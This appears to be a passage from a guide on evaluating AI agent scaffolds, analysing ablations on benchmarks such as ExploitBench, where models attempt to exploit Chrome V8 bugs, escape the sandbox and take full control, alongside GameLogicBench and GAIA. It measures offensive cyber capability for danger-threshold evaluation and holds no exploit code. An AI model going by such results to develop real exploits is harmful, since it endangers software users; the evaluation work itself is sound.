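Saturated tasks are a sensitive test for harm, because few of their outcomes change by chance. Villmow notes that a drop in performance even on the trivial program would mean the added complexity was harmful. In the SkillAudit tests, between 3.8% and 10.9% of scenarios got worse with the skill, depending on the agent and model. Some of those losses are probably due to chance, since each condition ran only once.

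Rerunning the baseline shows how many losses to expect. Suppose a plain agent has solved 60 tasks in earlier runs. On a rerun it fails one of them, while an agent with a new prompt fails nine different ones. The prompt is probably harmful (*p* = 0.02, exact test), though no test on those tasks could have shown it to be useful.

If a model with only a command line solves every task in a group, it has the capability those tasks test, regardless of what a better scaffold might add. Blocking the debugger or web search at release won't remove that capability. The evaluator can report the score with its lower bound and use her remaining runs on harder tasks.

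## Reporting results tier by tier

On ExploitBench, coaching raised the average score of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on general release at the time, from 68% to 69%. With coaching, the model broke out of the browser engine's sandbox on 27 of the 41 bugs, up from 21, but took full control on 16, down from 18. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the average, which is convenient for ranking models. For an ablation, evaluators need a separate result for each tier, because an average can hide a gain at one level of difficulty and a loss at another.

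### ExploitBench's tiers and arms

Each ExploitBench task gives the agent a known bug in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, along with the patch that fixed it. Lee and Brumley divide the work of exploiting the bug into five stages:

- Tier 5: the agent reaches the faulty code.
- Tier 4: it triggers the bug.
- Tier 3: it gains limited control inside the sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such bugs.
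- Tier 2: it gains control beyond the sandbox.
- Tier 1: it takes control of the program.

The tiers contain 16 capabilities, and a program checks each one without a human or AI judge. Tier 1 has two, partial and full control, which the paper reports in separate columns.

Lee and Brumley ran each of nine models three times on each of 41 bugs, with a limit of 300 turns per run. They count a model as reaching a tier on a bug if any of its three runs shows any capability in that tier. Success rates are lower when counted per run. For example, Mythos Preview reached Tier 2 on 51% of the bugs but in only 33% of its runs (41 of 123).

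The bare arm uses the same simple scaffold for every model. Its prompt already tells the agent not to give up, so "bare" means that the agent gets no reminders during the run, not that it gets no encouragement. The coaching arm adds three automatic reminders:

- The submit reminder appears after 50 turns in a row without a submission and asks the agent to submit whatever it has.
- The wrap-up reminder appears when 75% of the turns are gone. It tells the agent how many remain and asks it to concentrate on the highest capability still within reach.
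- The keep-going reminder appears when the agent stops calling tools before its turns run out.

A further arm, for GPT-5.5 only, replaces the simple scaffold with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Altogether, the design has 2,337 runs.

### What coaching changed

These are the most notable changes in the number of bugs on which each model reached a tier:

| Model | Tier | Bare | Coached | Smallest possible *p* |
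|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 3 | 13 | 22 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tier 3 | 16 | 8 | 0.008 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tier 4 | 23 | 11 | 0.0005 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Tier 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Mythos Preview | Tier 2 | 21 | 27 | 0.03 |
| Mythos Preview | Full control | 18 | 16 | 0.5 |

The last column, which is not from the paper, shows the smallest *p*-value that the exact paired test could give for each net change. This minimum occurs when every bug whose result changed moved in the same direction. GPT-5.5's net gain of nine could be nine gains and no losses (*p* = 0.004) or 12 gains and three losses (*p* = 0.04).

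The paper's table has six columns of counts for each of nine models, so it contains 54 comparisons between the bare and coaching arms. A Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0009. Even if every change went the same way, a comparison would need at least 12 bugs whose result changed between arms to be significant, and only Gemini's loss at Tier 4 is that large.

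This correction is stricter than necessary. In 23 of the 54 comparisons, both arms scored zero, so a false positive was impossible. Dividing by the other 31 gives a threshold of 0.0016. Gemini's loss at Tier 5, from 40 bugs to 29, could then pass too, but GPT-5.5's gain still could not. That gain would be convincing evidence only if someone had named GPT-5.5 at Tier 3 as the main comparison in advance.

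Every Tier 5 count in both arms is between 38 and 41, except Gemini's coached result. The agent receives the patch, so it can find the faulty code mostly by reading the patch. This tier is saturated, but it can still reveal a problem with the runs. If the number of bugs on which a model reaches the code drops from 40 to 29, the evaluator should suspect the runs before the model's ability.

In Gemini's coaching arm, the extra API failures ended runs early. The average cost per run fell from $28 to $20, while every other model's cost rose. The reminders may have caused the failures, or the provider may have been less reliable during those runs. Either way, Gemini's results in this arm are poor evidence that the advice itself made it worse at exploiting bugs.

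### Gains and losses bug by bug

Calculating the actual *p*-values requires the outcome for each bug in both arms, but for Mythos Preview's full control, one more published number is enough. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, reports that the model took full control of 21 bugs in at least one arm. It did so for 18 in the bare arm and 16 in the coaching arm, so coaching gained three bugs and lost five. This gives *p* = 0.73, so the difference is consistent with chance.

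For the other comparisons, an unofficial copy of the Lee and Brumley leaderboard lists the highest tier reached on each bug. Its totals for Tier 3 and full control match the paper's for these four models.

| Model | Outcome | Gains | Losses | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 3 or higher | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tier 3 or higher | 0 | 8 | 0.008 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tier 4 or higher | 0 | 10 | 0.002 |
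| Kimi K2.6 | Tier 3 or higher | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mythos Preview | Tier 2 or higher | 8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Mythos Preview | Full control | 3 | 5 | 0.73 |

Gemini's loss at Tier 4 is 10 bugs here and 12 in the paper, because the paper doesn't count a bug at Tier 4 if the agent showed a Tier 3 capability but no Tier 4 one. With 10 losses, the result is no longer significant after correction for 54 comparisons. On four of the 10 bugs, the coached agent has no recorded result, not even for reaching the faulty code, so those runs probably ended early. Without these four bugs, six losses remain and *p* rises to 0.03.

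The evidence for GPT-5.5's gain is stronger. With coaching, it reached Tier 3 on nine more bugs, and it still reached Tier 3 on every bug where it had done so without coaching. The gain could still be due to chance, since this is one of many comparisons, but it is the comparison most worth repeating.

### Codex with and without coaching

The paper gives these results for GPT-5.5's three arms:

| Arm | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Partial control | Full control | Mean cost per run |
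|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | $51 |
| Coached | 41 | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $67 |
| Codex | 41 | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $10 |

Codex did about as well as coaching at a fraction of the cost. Since the bare arm spent five times as much and reached Tier 3 on fewer bugs, extra spending can't explain Codex's gain. But Codex has its own prompts, context management and way of running tools, and the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. Lee and Brumley describe the improvement in what GPT-5.5 could ultimately achieve as small, because it amounts to one more capability on one bug.

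The copied leaderboard includes an arm that the paper lacks, Codex with coaching. It reached Tier 3 or higher on 32 bugs and Tier 2 or higher on 10. Together with the other three arms, it completes a factorial design with two components, so the interaction can be calculated for each tier:

- Tier 3 or higher: 32 − 22 − 20 + 13 = 3
- Tier 2 or higher: 10 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 10

At Tier 3, the gains from coaching and Codex are roughly additive. At Tier 2, neither helps alone, but together they take the agent beyond the sandbox on eight more bugs than the bare arm. Compared with Codex alone, the combination gains nine bugs and loses none (*p* = 0.004). An evaluator who looked only at Tier 3 would have missed this. The finding is exploratory and comes from a secondary copy of the data, but it's a good reason to run the combination again.

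### What the coaching arm can't show

The coaching arm turns on all three reminders together, so its results can't show which one mattered. The submit reminder could raise the score without making the agent more capable. If an agent has already built something that would earn Tier 3 but hasn't submitted it, the reminder will add a bug to the count. That would make the measurement more accurate, but it wouldn't mean that an attacker should use the reminder.

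The wrap-up reminder, which tells the agent to settle for what it can still reach, probably doesn't explain Mythos Preview's mixed result of five losses and three gains. The reminder appears at turn 225, but the model's successful attempts in the bare arm usually reached full control between turns 110 and 200. A difference this small could also be due to chance.

Testing each reminder would take three more arms, each with one reminder removed. For GPT-5.5, that is 3 × 41 × 3 = 369 runs, or about $25,000 at the coaching arm's average cost. Reading transcripts is a cheaper start. Lee and Brumley have published the public models' transcripts, so someone could count how often each reminder appeared and check whether the agent already had the capability when the submit reminder arrived.

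Agents in the coaching arm also did more work. Both arms had the same limit of 300 turns, but the keep-going reminder makes an agent use more of them. Average cost rose by 30% for GPT-5.5 and 46% for Mythos Preview. Some of GPT-5.5's nine extra bugs may therefore come from longer runs, which a bare "Continue" might also have produced. Plotting bugs at Tier 3 against turns used would show whether the coached agent found more bugs in the same number of turns.

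Lee and Brumley argue that a shortage of turns does not explain why most models stall, because stalled runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. This shows that the limit rarely stopped the agents, but more work might still have helped. An agent that quit at turn 120, for example, might have achieved another Tier 3 success if it had continued.

They keep coaching out of their headline results because some models follow reminders during a run and others ignore them, so a coached score would mix skill at exploiting bugs with willingness to follow instructions. They describe the coaching arm as a way to test sensitivity to the scaffold, not to find the best coaching for each model. They also warn against using coached scores as a training reward, since a model trained that way could learn to depend on the reminders.

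This is a sound choice for comparing models, but each model's better arm is more relevant to a danger threshold. Mythos Preview's combined count of 21 bugs is higher still, but it comes from six runs per bug instead of three, and six bare runs might have matched that count.

### Nested tiers and passage rates

Tiers are nested if reaching one means having reached all the easier ones. ExploitBench's stages follow that order in principle, but its scoring doesn't enforce it. The scoring program checks each capability independently, and some bugs rarely produce a visible crash, so an agent can earn Tier 3 without Tier 4. A run also ends as soon as the agent takes full control, even if it never submitted anything that would earn Tier 2. The simplest fix is to count each bug at the hardest tier the agent reached and at every easier tier, as in the bug-by-bug table.

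With nested counts, an evaluator can calculate a conditional passage rate:

passage rate = bugs at the harder tier or above / bugs at the easier tier or above

These rates show where agents get stuck. In the bare arm, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM 5.1 mostly stopped after triggering the bug. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini often gained limited control but almost never got beyond the sandbox.

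How tiers are counted can change the direction of a result. With the paper's counts, Gemini's passage rate from Tier 4 to Tier 3 rises from 16/23 (70%) in the bare arm to 8/11 (73%) with coaching. With nested counts, it falls from 16/26 (62%) to 8/16 (50%). The number of bugs at Tier 3 halves with either method, which the percentages alone don't show.

A passage rate between tiers should include every bug on which the model reached the starting tier. Lee and Brumley put Mythos Preview's passage rate from Tier 3 to Tier 2 at essentially 1, but they consider only the 21 bugs on which it reached Tier 2 or higher. By their own counts it reached Tier 3 on 35 bugs, so the rate is 21/35, or 60%, and the sandbox did stop this model fairly often.

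Coaching also changes the denominator. With coaching, Mythos Preview's rate of going from Tier 2 to full control falls from 18/21 (86%) to 16/27 (59%). The coached agent got beyond the sandbox on more bugs, and the additional ones are probably harder to take to full control, so the rate would likely fall even if coaching had no effect on the last step.

Restricting the comparison to bugs on which the agent reached Tier 2 in both arms doesn't solve the problem. The leaderboard copy has 21 such bugs, and the agent took full control on 17 without coaching and 13 with it. The restriction leaves out three bugs on which coaching got the agent past the sandbox and on to full control. The fair comparison uses all 41 bugs in both arms, which gives 18 without coaching and 16 with it. Passage rates help locate an obstacle, but the effect of an addition should be measured with counts that share a fixed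 denominator.

### Tiers that group tasks

ExploitBench's tiers group outcomes, so a single bug can count towards all five. Tiers can also group tasks, as in *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which tested coding agents on 72 tasks that each involve adding a rule of play to a video game. An Atom task concerns one isolated rule, a Combo task several rules that interact, and a Repo task a feature inside a real, usually much larger, project. Each task belongs to one tier and the agent either solves it or doesn't, so each tier's denominator is fixed, the tier counts add up to the total, and passage rates don't apply.

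They ran several models in more than one scaffold. Qwen-3.8-Max solved these numbers of tasks:

| Tier | Tasks | Codex | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom | 21 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Combo | 28 | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| Repo | 23 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| All | 72 | 19 | 21 | 32 |

Changing from Codex to Claude Code raised the number of solved tasks by 13, but only one of those was an Atom task. Codex had left nine Atom tasks unsolved, so a ceiling doesn't explain the small gain there. The scaffold seems to matter more when rules interact, though Claude Code also used about four times as many turns and cost more than three times as much.

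The numbers within each tier are small, and each configuration in the table ran once. When Che and colleagues ran Qwen-3.8-Max three times, it solved 45 tasks at least once but only 20 every time. Those figures imply that two runs of the same configuration would differ on about 17 of the 72 tasks on average. The net gain of eight Combo tasks could easily consist of 11 gains and three losses, which gives *p* = 0.06.

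Reporting by tier also helps locate contamination. Most Repo tasks come from public projects. In a separate test with open internet access, four of five configurations retrieved the original source code, and all four solved more Repo tasks than they did without access. Adding a browser could falsely raise scores in the same way, mostly on the largest tasks.

Three human annotators set the tiers before the evaluation, according to how much of a game each task involved. Tiers based on scope don't always match difficulty. For example, GLM-5.2 in OpenCode solved about 22% of Repo tasks and 21% of Combo tasks. But fixing the boundaries in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing boundaries that suit her conclusion. With Mythos Preview, coaching looks helpful if the boundary is at the sandbox but slightly harmful if it is at full control. Sorting tasks by their baseline scores is worse, because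 it introduces regression to the mean.

### A reporting template

Some information applies to a whole arm and needs stating only once. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model*, which concerns claims that AI systems have solved open mathematical problems, proposes a template with four headings: identity, policy, budget and trace. In an ablation, the evaluator could use them as follows:

- Identity: the versions of the model, scaffold and task set, and who ran the arm.
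- Policy: the full text of every added prompt or reminder, its trigger and the scoring rule.
- Budget: the limits on turns and tokens, the number of runs per task and what the agent actually used.
- Trace: where to find the transcripts and the outcome of every run.

It can even be unclear who ran an arm. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic say Anthropic ran all the Claude models on ExploitBench and the benchmark's authors verified the results, but the ExploitBench paper says its authors alone conducted all the experiments.

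The evaluator then fills in a table with one column for each model and tier. It should include tiers where nothing changed, because readers need to know how many comparisons she made. Here are three columns for ExploitBench:

| | GPT-5.5, Tier 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Tier 3 | Mythos Preview, full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare arm | 13 of 41 | 16 of 41 | 18 of 41 |
| Coaching arm | 22 of 41 | 8 of 41 | 16 of 41 |
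| Headroom in the bare arm | 28 bugs | 25 bugs | 23 bugs |
| Gains and losses | 9 and 0 | 0 and 8 | 3 and 5 |
| Effect in percentage points (95% interval) | +22 (+9 to +35) | −20 (−32 to −7) | −5 (−18 to +9) |
| Mean cost per run, bare and coached | $51 and $67 | $28 and $20 | $204 and $299 |
| Exclusions and missing runs | Every bug has a result in both arms | 11 bugs have no coached result, including 2 of the 8 losses | One of the five lost bugs had two coached runs instead of three |

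The intervals come from the average difference per bug and its standard error, a rough method with only 41 bugs. They cover only these best-of-three outcomes and are not corrected for multiple comparisons. Costs are given for the whole arm because one run can pass through several tiers. The paper averages them over "all kept runs", so a complete table would also give the number of runs dropped from each arm.

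The count fell from 18 to 16 with the reminders, but the interval in the last column still allows a gain of up to 9 points, or nearly four more bugs under full control. The drop alone is therefore not enough reason to leave the reminders out when estimating the most that Mythos Preview can do. An evaluator concerned with a danger threshold should keep the coaching arm and run it again.

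## Repeating the ablation on a new model

When an evaluator reuses a scaffold on a newer model, her conclusions from the earlier ablation may not hold. On ExploitBench, coaching raised GPT-5.5's score but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and Liu found that reflection helped a large Llama model on a benchmark where it hurt a small one.

### Why an effect may not carry over

The new model may already do without the component what the old one did only with it. According to the blog post *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks*, Anthropic's application-building scaffold used to divide the work into "sprints", and Anthropic dropped that step once Opus 4.6 could stay coherent without it.

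Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, suggest a way to predict this. They had three models revise the scaffold of a coding agent in eight programming languages, and tested the results on 50 new tasks per language. The gains came largely from preventing careless mistakes, such as submitting code that doesn't compile. Gains were close to zero where such mistakes were rare, which was the case for Python with every model and for GPT-5-mini in every language. (GPT-5-mini also revised its own scaffold, so its gains may have been small because it did so badly.) An evaluator can therefore count how often the new model's plain runs contain the mistakes that a component is meant to prevent. If there are hardly any, the component will probably help little.

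A new model may also have learned to use tools in a different format. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another. But a model doesn't always need its developer's own scaffold. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of 45 hard software repairs in Anthropic's Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

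Sometimes a simple detail of the scaffold causes the difference. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate on 445 other repairs was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than the other two scaffolds'. In 34 of its runs, the model's reply hit a length limit and OpenCode didn't ask it to continue. 33 of those runs failed. A model that writes shorter replies would rarely have this problem. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard repairs, but by less than 2 points on the larger set.

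### The difference of differences

To measure how much an effect depends on the model, the evaluator subtracts one model's gain from the other's:

interaction = (model B with the component − model B without it) − (model A with the component − model A without it)

LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRefine*, provide a clear example. They gave seven models tasks that require several coordinated tool calls, ten times each, and had the models criticise and revise their own programs before running them. This self-critique lowered the scores of five models and raised those of two. Here are one of each:

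| Model | Without self-critique | With self-critique | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (A) | 67% | 62% | −5 points |
| Gemma-4-26B (B) | 50% | 71% | +21 points |

The interaction is 21 − (−5) = 26 points. GPT-4o leads by 17 points without self-critique and trails by 9 with it. A ranking reverses whenever the interaction favours the trailing model and is larger than the other model's lead. The best method tested was having the models check their programs against a task-specific list of rules, and with it they scored 86% and 85%. An evaluator comparing the highest score each model can reach would consider them tied.

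Noise can also reverse a ranking. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five scaffolds on 156 cases about banking rules. One model came first in one scaffold and last in another, but the test for an interaction between model and scaffold gave *p* = 0.07.

An effect hasn't necessarily disappeared because it is significant for the old model and not for the new one. Suppose a debugger adds 10 points for the old model and 4 for the new one, each with a standard error of 4. The first gain is significant (*p* = 0.01) and the second isn't (*p* = 0.32). But the difference between the gains is 6 points with a standard error of 5.7, so the debugger may help both models equally.

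Showing that an effect has changed between models takes more tasks than detecting the effect in one model. In the earlier sample-size example, detecting a 10-point gain for one model took about 155 tasks. On the same assumptions, detecting a 10-point difference between two models' gains takes about 300 tasks in each of four arms. The evaluator usually doesn't need to make this comparison, because her decision depends only on the component's effect on the new model.

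### Starace's comparison on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a larger test of this interaction and registered its predictions before collecting data. It covered five models and three scaffolds:

- ReAct, with a single agent
- planner-actor-rater, in which the model plays three roles and the rater can send an answer back for more work
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes one plan and then carries it out

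Each combination attempted each of 139 GAIA questions three times, 53 from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without an error. Starace predicted that the gap between the best and worst scaffolds would be smaller for the strongest models.

The table shows that gap in percentage points. The last column compares only the second and third scaffolds, and a positive number means planner-actor-rater did better.

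| Model | Level 1, robust slice | Level 2, all attempts | Level 2, robust slice | Level 2, robust slice, same tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 | +26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 | +3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 | +1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 | −11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 | −4 |

The "robust slice" leaves out 314 attempts that failed after Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an unexpected error code. All involved Claude models in the two scaffolds with a planner. Counting these attempts as failures makes those scaffolds look worse than they are. Leaving them out may make the scaffolds look better than they are, because the error arose after the software had deleted earlier web addresses from a long conversation, and long attempts are probably more common on hard questions. The gap for Opus at Level 2 is therefore probably between 14 and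 28 points.

Starace rejects the prediction, since Opus is the strongest of the three Claude models and has the largest gap at Level 2 in the robust slice. But ReAct had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. ReAct was the worst scaffold for Opus and Sonnet at Level 2, so the tools could account for much of the gap. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, Opus's scores differ by only 1 point and Haiku's by 26, which is what Starace predicted. Gemini, also a strong model, doesn't fit that pattern, because it scored 11 points higher with the third scaffold than with the second.

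The study provides good evidence that scaffold effects depend on the model (*p* < 0.0001 for the interaction, with or without the excluded attempts), but weak evidence on whether those effects grow or shrink as models improve.

It also shows that the way errors are handled can decide a ranking. At Level 2, GPT-5.5 beat Opus by 21 points with ReAct. With planner-actor-rater, Opus led GPT-5.5 by 6 points in the robust slice but trailed it by 8 when the errors counted as failures.

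### Studies that seem to disagree

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences in success. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each. For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

Both figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18 points, so the effect could be large. The token figure depends on Goose, the scaffold with the lowest reported token use, which averages about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen. That seems too few to include the instructions and conversation that an agent rereads every turn, so some of the gap may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Liu and Han calculated the cost of each run from its own token counts, and their most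 expensive scaffold cost between 1.03 and 4 times as much as the cheapest, depending on the model and tasks.

In the post *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed HAL's leaderboard data on 18 models. In some cases, switching from a general scaffold to one built for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. After they controlled for price and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did. On GAIA, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed; 50% would mean that the order under one scaffold was unrelated to the order under another.

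These data didn't come from an experiment designed to separate the influence of the model from that of the scaffold, and most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. The share of variation each explains also depends on which models and scaffolds are in the sample. If the models are all close to the frontier and the scaffolds range from general to highly specialised, scaffolds will explain more.

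LeVine and colleagues' ablation suggests the opposite of Starace's conclusion. They removed groups of rules from the checklist that the models used to check their programs. Removing the rules on choosing tools lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 15.8 points and GPT-4o's by only 1.2. Removing the rules on how to call a tool lowered their scores by 14.6 and 5.8 points, respectively. LeVine and colleagues conclude that stronger models need less explicit guidance. The differences are too large to be run-to-run noise, but their explanation is based on two models that were almost equally good at these tasks. The models scored 64% and 67% without the checklist, and both scored 86% with it.

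Much of the disagreement disappears once the outcome, the scaffolds and the tasks are taken into account:

- **Outcome.** Vats and Golev's factor of 40 and Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 100 concern cost. Both are compatible with small differences in pass rate.
- **Range of scaffolds.** Vats and Golev compared three general coding agents that can all do much the same things. Starace's scaffolds differed in their tools, and many of Gundlach and colleagues' were built for one benchmark.
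- **Tasks.** In Starace's robust slice, the gap for Opus was 3 points at Level 1, where it already solved over 80% of questions with every scaffold, and 28 at Level 2.

The kind of component probably matters too. Rules that a strong model can work out from the documentation should lose value as models improve. A debugger or a search tool may gain value, because a stronger model can do more with the results. No study here tests this directly, but it would explain how LeVine et al. and Starace could both be right.

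### A schedule for the new model

The evaluator can avoid repeating the whole ablation by working in three steps.

1. She runs the minimal arm and the inherited full scaffold on all the tasks, twice each. The repeats are needed because, in Liu and Han's data on the 45 hard repairs, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks (the median), and so did rerunning the same scaffold.
2. She sets aside the tiers that are saturated in the minimal arm, and removes components from the full scaffold one at a time on the remaining tiers. If money is short, she starts with components whose target mistake has become rare.
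3. She tests new additions last, choosing them from the failures that remain. The developer's own tool format is a good candidate if the transcripts contain many malformed calls.

With five components and 100 tasks, 40 of them in a saturated tier, the first step takes 400 runs. The second step skips the saturated tier, so it takes 5 × 60 × 2 = 600 runs instead of 1,000.

The first step already says a good deal. Suppose the old model solved 40 tasks with the minimal scaffold and 55 with the full one. The new model might produce any of these results:

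| Minimal | Full | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | The scaffold as a whole still helps | Look for parts that no longer contribute |
| 70 | 71 | The parts are useless, or gains and losses cancel out | Remove parts one at a time, then try adding them singly to the minimal arm |
| 70 | 58 | Something in the old scaffold does harm | Check for format errors and cut-off replies before removing parts |

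In the third case, an evaluator who ran only the inherited scaffold would have reported 58 for a model that can solve 70 with almost no help.

### When to reuse an old result

An old result holds for the model version, scaffold, budget and tasks that produced it. For a new model, it is mainly useful for deciding what to test first.

*MemoHarness* (2026) provides some evidence that a whole scaffold can transfer. It tuned a scaffold on GPT-5.3-Codex and moved it unchanged to six other models. All six improved on a benchmark of command-line tasks, by 3.8 to 23.3 points. The held-out set for this benchmark has only 18 tasks, so the smallest gains amount to about one task. These results are a good reason to start with the inherited scaffold, but they don't show that every part of it still helps.

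If the evaluator can run only the first step, she can keep components that helped the old model, provided the full scaffold still beats the minimal one. Keeping a useless component mainly uses extra tokens. She should be more reluctant to rely on an old finding that a component did nothing, especially if a floor effect could have hidden its value.
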